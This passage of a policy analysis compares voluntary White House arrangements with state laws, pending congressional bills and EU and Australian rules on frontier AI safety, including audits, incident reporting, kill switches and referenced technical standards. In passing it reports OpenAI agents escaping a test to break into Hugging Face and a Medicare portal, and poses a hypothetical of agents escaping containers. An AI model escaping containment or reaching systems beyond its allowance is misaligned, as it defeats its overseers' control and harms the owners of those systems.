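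A promise made under threat also depends on the threat lasting. If a court ruled that using a hosted model is not an export, the government would lose its main means of holding Anthropic to its June promises. Anthropic might keep them anyway, but it would again be free to revise its commitments, as it did in February.

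## What binding rules would add

A statute would bind developers even if they dropped the promises they made to the White House, but how much protection it added would depend on what it required. The first American laws on frontier models mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, so the companies still decide how much protection is enough.

### What the states require

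California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. If they change the framework significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

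New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds and duties are similar, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further on verification by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

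SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but it sets no minimum level of protection. New York takes the same approach. A developer could apparently comply by stating that it defends its weights only against amateur hackers and then doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says more broadly that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The testing organisation METR published a sample framework, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based mainly on a European code and partly on SB 53. METR warns in it that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

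The duty to follow a published framework still has some force. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that a false statement about security mattered to customers, but California's attorney general would need to show only that the company broke its own published rule. But companies can rewrite their rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers security and includes the company's own process for changing the document.

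Stricter bills have failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in California in 2024, and New York dropped a proposed ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, modest bills that mirror industry practice have become law while the most demanding ones have not.

California added two laws on outside checks in 2026. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Together the laws help define who may call themselves an independent auditor, which the September accord leaves open, but they do less to define what an auditor should check a model against.

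On 18 November, Newsom proposed to fill that gap. Under his plan, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature has yet to enact these recommendations. That week the state also sued OpenAI under existing law, alleging that it developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

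### Laws and promises compared

The table sets the two federal arrangements beside the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bipartisan bill in the House.

| Question | Review framework | Accord | State laws | FRONTIER Act (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that volunteer a model above a secret threshold | Six signatories | In California and New York, mainly developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones |
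| What must they disclose? | The model, to the government | Findings, to a board committee | Safety frameworks and model reports to the public; incidents to the state | Similar reports, plus serious risks from models used internally |
| Who verifies? | Government evaluators and the NSA director | An auditor or evaluator the company picks | Independent auditors in Illinois from 2028; a state oversight office in New York | Verifiers licensed by the federal government |
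| What does a breach cost? | No set penalty | No set penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| How long does the duty last? | Until the company leaves or a president ends it | Until the company leaves | Until the state repeals it or Congress overrides it | Until Congress repeals it |
| How fast can it change? | Whenever officials choose | Whenever the signatories agree | The legislature must vote, but companies can revise their own frameworks | Congress must vote to change the duties |

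The framework is the only one of these that gives government testers access to a model before release. State laws do more for the public by letting people read a developer's safety rules and learn when the developer changes them.

The maximum penalties vary widely. If a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue broke one rule for 30 days, and the states counted this as a single violation, California and New York could each fine it up to $1 million for a first offence, which is 0.0025 per cent of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $30 million. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.2 billion. A $1 million fine would matter little to such a company, though a public finding that it broke the law might.

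### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill divides developers into three tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents and publish transparency reports. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.

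The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the very largest developers to keep a licensed verifier on continuing assignment. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a term the bill defines. This test is more demanding than the one in the accord, which is whether controls work "as intended". According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), state attorneys general could opt in to enforce the reporting rules alongside the U.S. attorney general, which would matter if an administration were reluctant to act.

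The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

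Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that case. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model and escaped during a test.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model for 30 days before release, and again after a substantial modification. The NSA could extend the review by 30 days. It would check whether the model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons or cyberattacks. MeriTalk reports that a company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.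 The voluntary framework doesn't give developers that protection, since Trump's order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

Senators have several plans of their own:

- Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing a safety bill in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought no other bill had a chance before 2027.
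- Senators were also debating a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 to make deployment conditional on compliance with a testing programme at the Energy Department, with steep daily fines. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that bill.
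- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles in October, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants the government to have a role in testing.
- Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

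None of these had become law by 4 December. Every pending bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by then.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets them add to it. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline under a ceiling but keep it under a floor. If New York kept its deadline, a company operating nationwide would probably follow it everywhere.

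Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June, would have preempted state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower and would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws, but no bill text has followed.

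Opponents of a floor worry about the cost of complying with many different laws. Londono (2026) argues for a single preemptive statute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, saying that the United States has already learned from other digital technologies that a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing. The cost looks modest for now, since California and New York use nearly the same thresholds and CSIS finds that four measures recur across state and foreign rules. It would rise if California adopted Newsom's plan and other states wrote different versions.

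The opposite worry is that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. More than a dozen organisations made this argument to the Senate in a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. A ceiling would be easier to defend if the federal rule were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced. Lieu has said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a ceiling.

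### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, while Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counted at least 250 in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would need four or five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster.

That is plausible, because several Republicans favour AI rules. Cruz said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). But Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, an override would need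 11 or 12 Republican senators and 34 to 40 Republican representatives.

Wiblin expects supporters to attach AI rules to legislation that Congress has to pass. He also thinks some measures, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft and perhaps requiring incident reports, could attract large bipartisan majorities. A modest law is therefore more likely than one that lets the government block a release.

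From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena officials and companies even without a new law. WilmerHale expects them to ask how staffing changes have affected the independence of the Commerce Department's testing centre. They could also ask for the review framework, and might learn more about its terms than any company or journalist has published.

### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear and biological safety

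*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have the government decide how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

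This approach is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control's biosafety levels. Under the biosafety levels, a laboratory working with a deadly airborne virus must have sealed rooms and filtered air, whatever its budget, while one studying harmless bacteria needs little more than a sink and lab coats.

Unlike a virus, which stays about as dangerous from year to year, an AI model can become better at hacking when users give it more tools or more time to reason, so agencies would have to reassess models regularly. Six months is also a short time to agree on thresholds that researchers still dispute.

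Federal examiners would work inside the largest developers, as they do at big banks and nuclear plants, with full access to models and facilities. This would solve the problem of auditors depending on developers for their fees. The proposal's third part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and could face civil penalties for hiding them. The proposal attributes the current lack of such accountability partly to legal protections written for conventional weapons.

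### Europe and Australia

The European Union already requires security measures as well as documents about them. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. A code of practice from July 2025 explains in detail how to comply. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026.

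After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate. Frontier companies operating there would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not released a draft, a start date or a definition of a frontier company, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

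If reporting an incident can lead to a fine, a company has less reason to search its logs for incidents. American bills will face this problem, which Australian lawmakers have also considered. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended expanding limits on how regulators can use what a company voluntarily discloses about an incident. The government agreed to explore similar protections but has not promised to include them in the law.

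### Why Anthropic and OpenAI ask for rules

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, on the day Trump signed his order. Anthropic followed with its own framework eight days later and has since given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and admit outside evaluators. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department.

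The most obvious reason for such a law is competition. A company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a legal duty would make both wait. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders, who wrote on 30 November that shared standards were needed so that cautious developers were not "at a competitive disadvantage". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for a legal speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. Both companies had recently paused or delayed training, so they had already accepted some of the burden they wanted their rivals to share.

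Anthropic's bill would also protect Anthropic by limiting the government's power to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could do so, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. If courts interpret these limits as covering export controls, a letter like the one that took Fable offline in June would no longer be enough to stop a model.

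The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so Anthropic would not have to follow any stricter rules California adopts on those subjects. Anthropic had urged Congress not to preempt state laws without a robust federal framework, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic considers its own bill robust enough.

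It is harder to argue that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups. Its proposed rules cover only very large models and exempt developers with annual AI revenue of $500 million or less, unless their yearly research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic also proposed penalties linked to worldwide revenue, which would cost the company far more than California's $1 million penalty.

It is hard to tell from a company's general support for regulation which rules it would accept. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found many proposals but no clear rules. Lawmakers can learn more from the terms on which a company would let the government stop a release, and Anthropic has at least put its terms in writing.

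### The case for staying voluntary

Officials can set up a voluntary arrangement quickly. Trump's agencies wrote the review framework in 60 days, while the FRONTIER Act has been before the House for more than four months. But part of that speed came from skipping public comment, and legislation can also let officials act fast. The June order against Anthropic, the quickest intervention of the year, relied on powers that Lutnick traced to a 2018 statute.

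Secrecy is another reason, because officials can't debate the NSA's attack methods in public. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* also argues that early knowledge of new models may give the government a strategic advantage worth keeping private. A public law can still refer to a secret test, as the Gottheimer bill would by assigning the review to the NSA. The secrecy around the framework is harder to justify. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

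The science is also immature, which is probably the best argument against detailed rules. The latest attempt to rate jailbreaks is a scale from the Frontier Model Forum. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum has published a first version but advises against relying on it while comments are open, until 21 December. If lawmakers wrote such a scale into a statute now, its mistakes might stay in law for years. Semafor compares the situation to aviation in the 1920s, when safe flight was still decades away.

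Congress's first aviation safety law, passed in 1926, required the government to license pilots and inspect aircraft, which officials could do without fully understanding why planes crashed. AI developers can likewise report incidents, keep logs and respond to alerts before anyone knows how to measure alignment.

Competition with China worries people in both parties. In May, IAPS's *After Mythos* put Chinese AI roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and a law that slowed only American companies could shrink that lead. A review of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, might delay customers' access to a model by that long, but the developer could keep training its next model during the review. A legal limit on training would set American developers back more. Rules on protecting weights could preserve the lead, because a Chinese agency that stole a model would catch up at once.

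### The case for law

A law applies even to companies that would prefer not to take part in voluntary arrangements. On 1 December Amazon, which has not signed the accord, introduced Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. The review framework reportedly doesn't cover open models either. But California's law applies if Amazon used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Ergo.

Legal duties also give outsiders information they could not otherwise demand. Australian officials learned of the Medicare break-in because OpenAI chose to write to them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, waiting for better science is also risky, because developers may understand their own systems less each year.

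A good statute would also restrain the government. Congress could require officials to publish their criteria, explain their decisions and let developers appeal, none of which they did in June. A company now has no enforceable duties under the accord but could still suddenly lose a product, so even one that dislikes regulation has a reason to prefer a law.

A law may go unenforced if an administration prefers self-policing. The administration could leave posts empty or bring no cases, and Congress cannot easily force it to act. Enforcement by state attorneys general, as in the FRONTIER Act, offers some protection against this. A law can also omit incidents it should cover, as the kill-switch bill may do by leaving out those that begin in tests.

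### A statute that refers to a technical standard

Lawmakers don't have to choose between a vague duty and detailed rules that go out of date. They can write the duty into law and refer to a technical standard for the details. There are three main ways to do this:

1. **A fixed edition.** The law names one version of a standard. Companies know exactly what to do, but officials or lawmakers must act again before a newer version binds anyone.
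2. **The current edition.** The law refers to whatever version is in force. The rules keep up, but whoever updates the standard can in effect change the law.
3. **A safe harbour.** The law sets a general duty, and a company that follows the standard gets some legal protection. It may use another method if it can show that the method works. Europe's code of practice serves a similar purpose, and Ohio has offered companies a defence in data-breach lawsuits since 2018 if they follow a recognised security framework such as NIST's.

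Suppose Congress passes a law in March 2027 requiring developers to keep agents under test off the open internet, using measures at least as strong as those in the latest edition of NIST's standard. The first edition calls for containers. In July, agents at one company escape from their containers. In September, NIST publishes a second edition that calls for virtual machines, and it becomes binding in December without another vote in Congress. If the law had named the first edition, developers could legally have kept using containers.

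The second method raises a constitutional problem if a private group writes the standard, because courts have objected to letting companies make binding rules for their competitors. The problem is smaller if the government approves each edition. Congress already uses this method for federal agencies' computers. NIST drafts the minimum security standards, and the Commerce Secretary makes them binding.

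OpenAI supports something similar in its October blueprint, which proposes agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. SB 53 contains a weak version, requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. But a law that refers to a standard is only as strong as that standard, so if NIST's document only advised companies to take "appropriate" measures, the law would add little to a voluntary promise.

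Standards also arrive late. Congress could set a deadline for NIST and name a temporary rule that applies if NIST misses it. Congress could base that rule on existing guidance, such as the October federal practices on containing agents, rewritten as requirements. Companies that found the temporary rule clumsy would then have a reason to help NIST finish a better standard.
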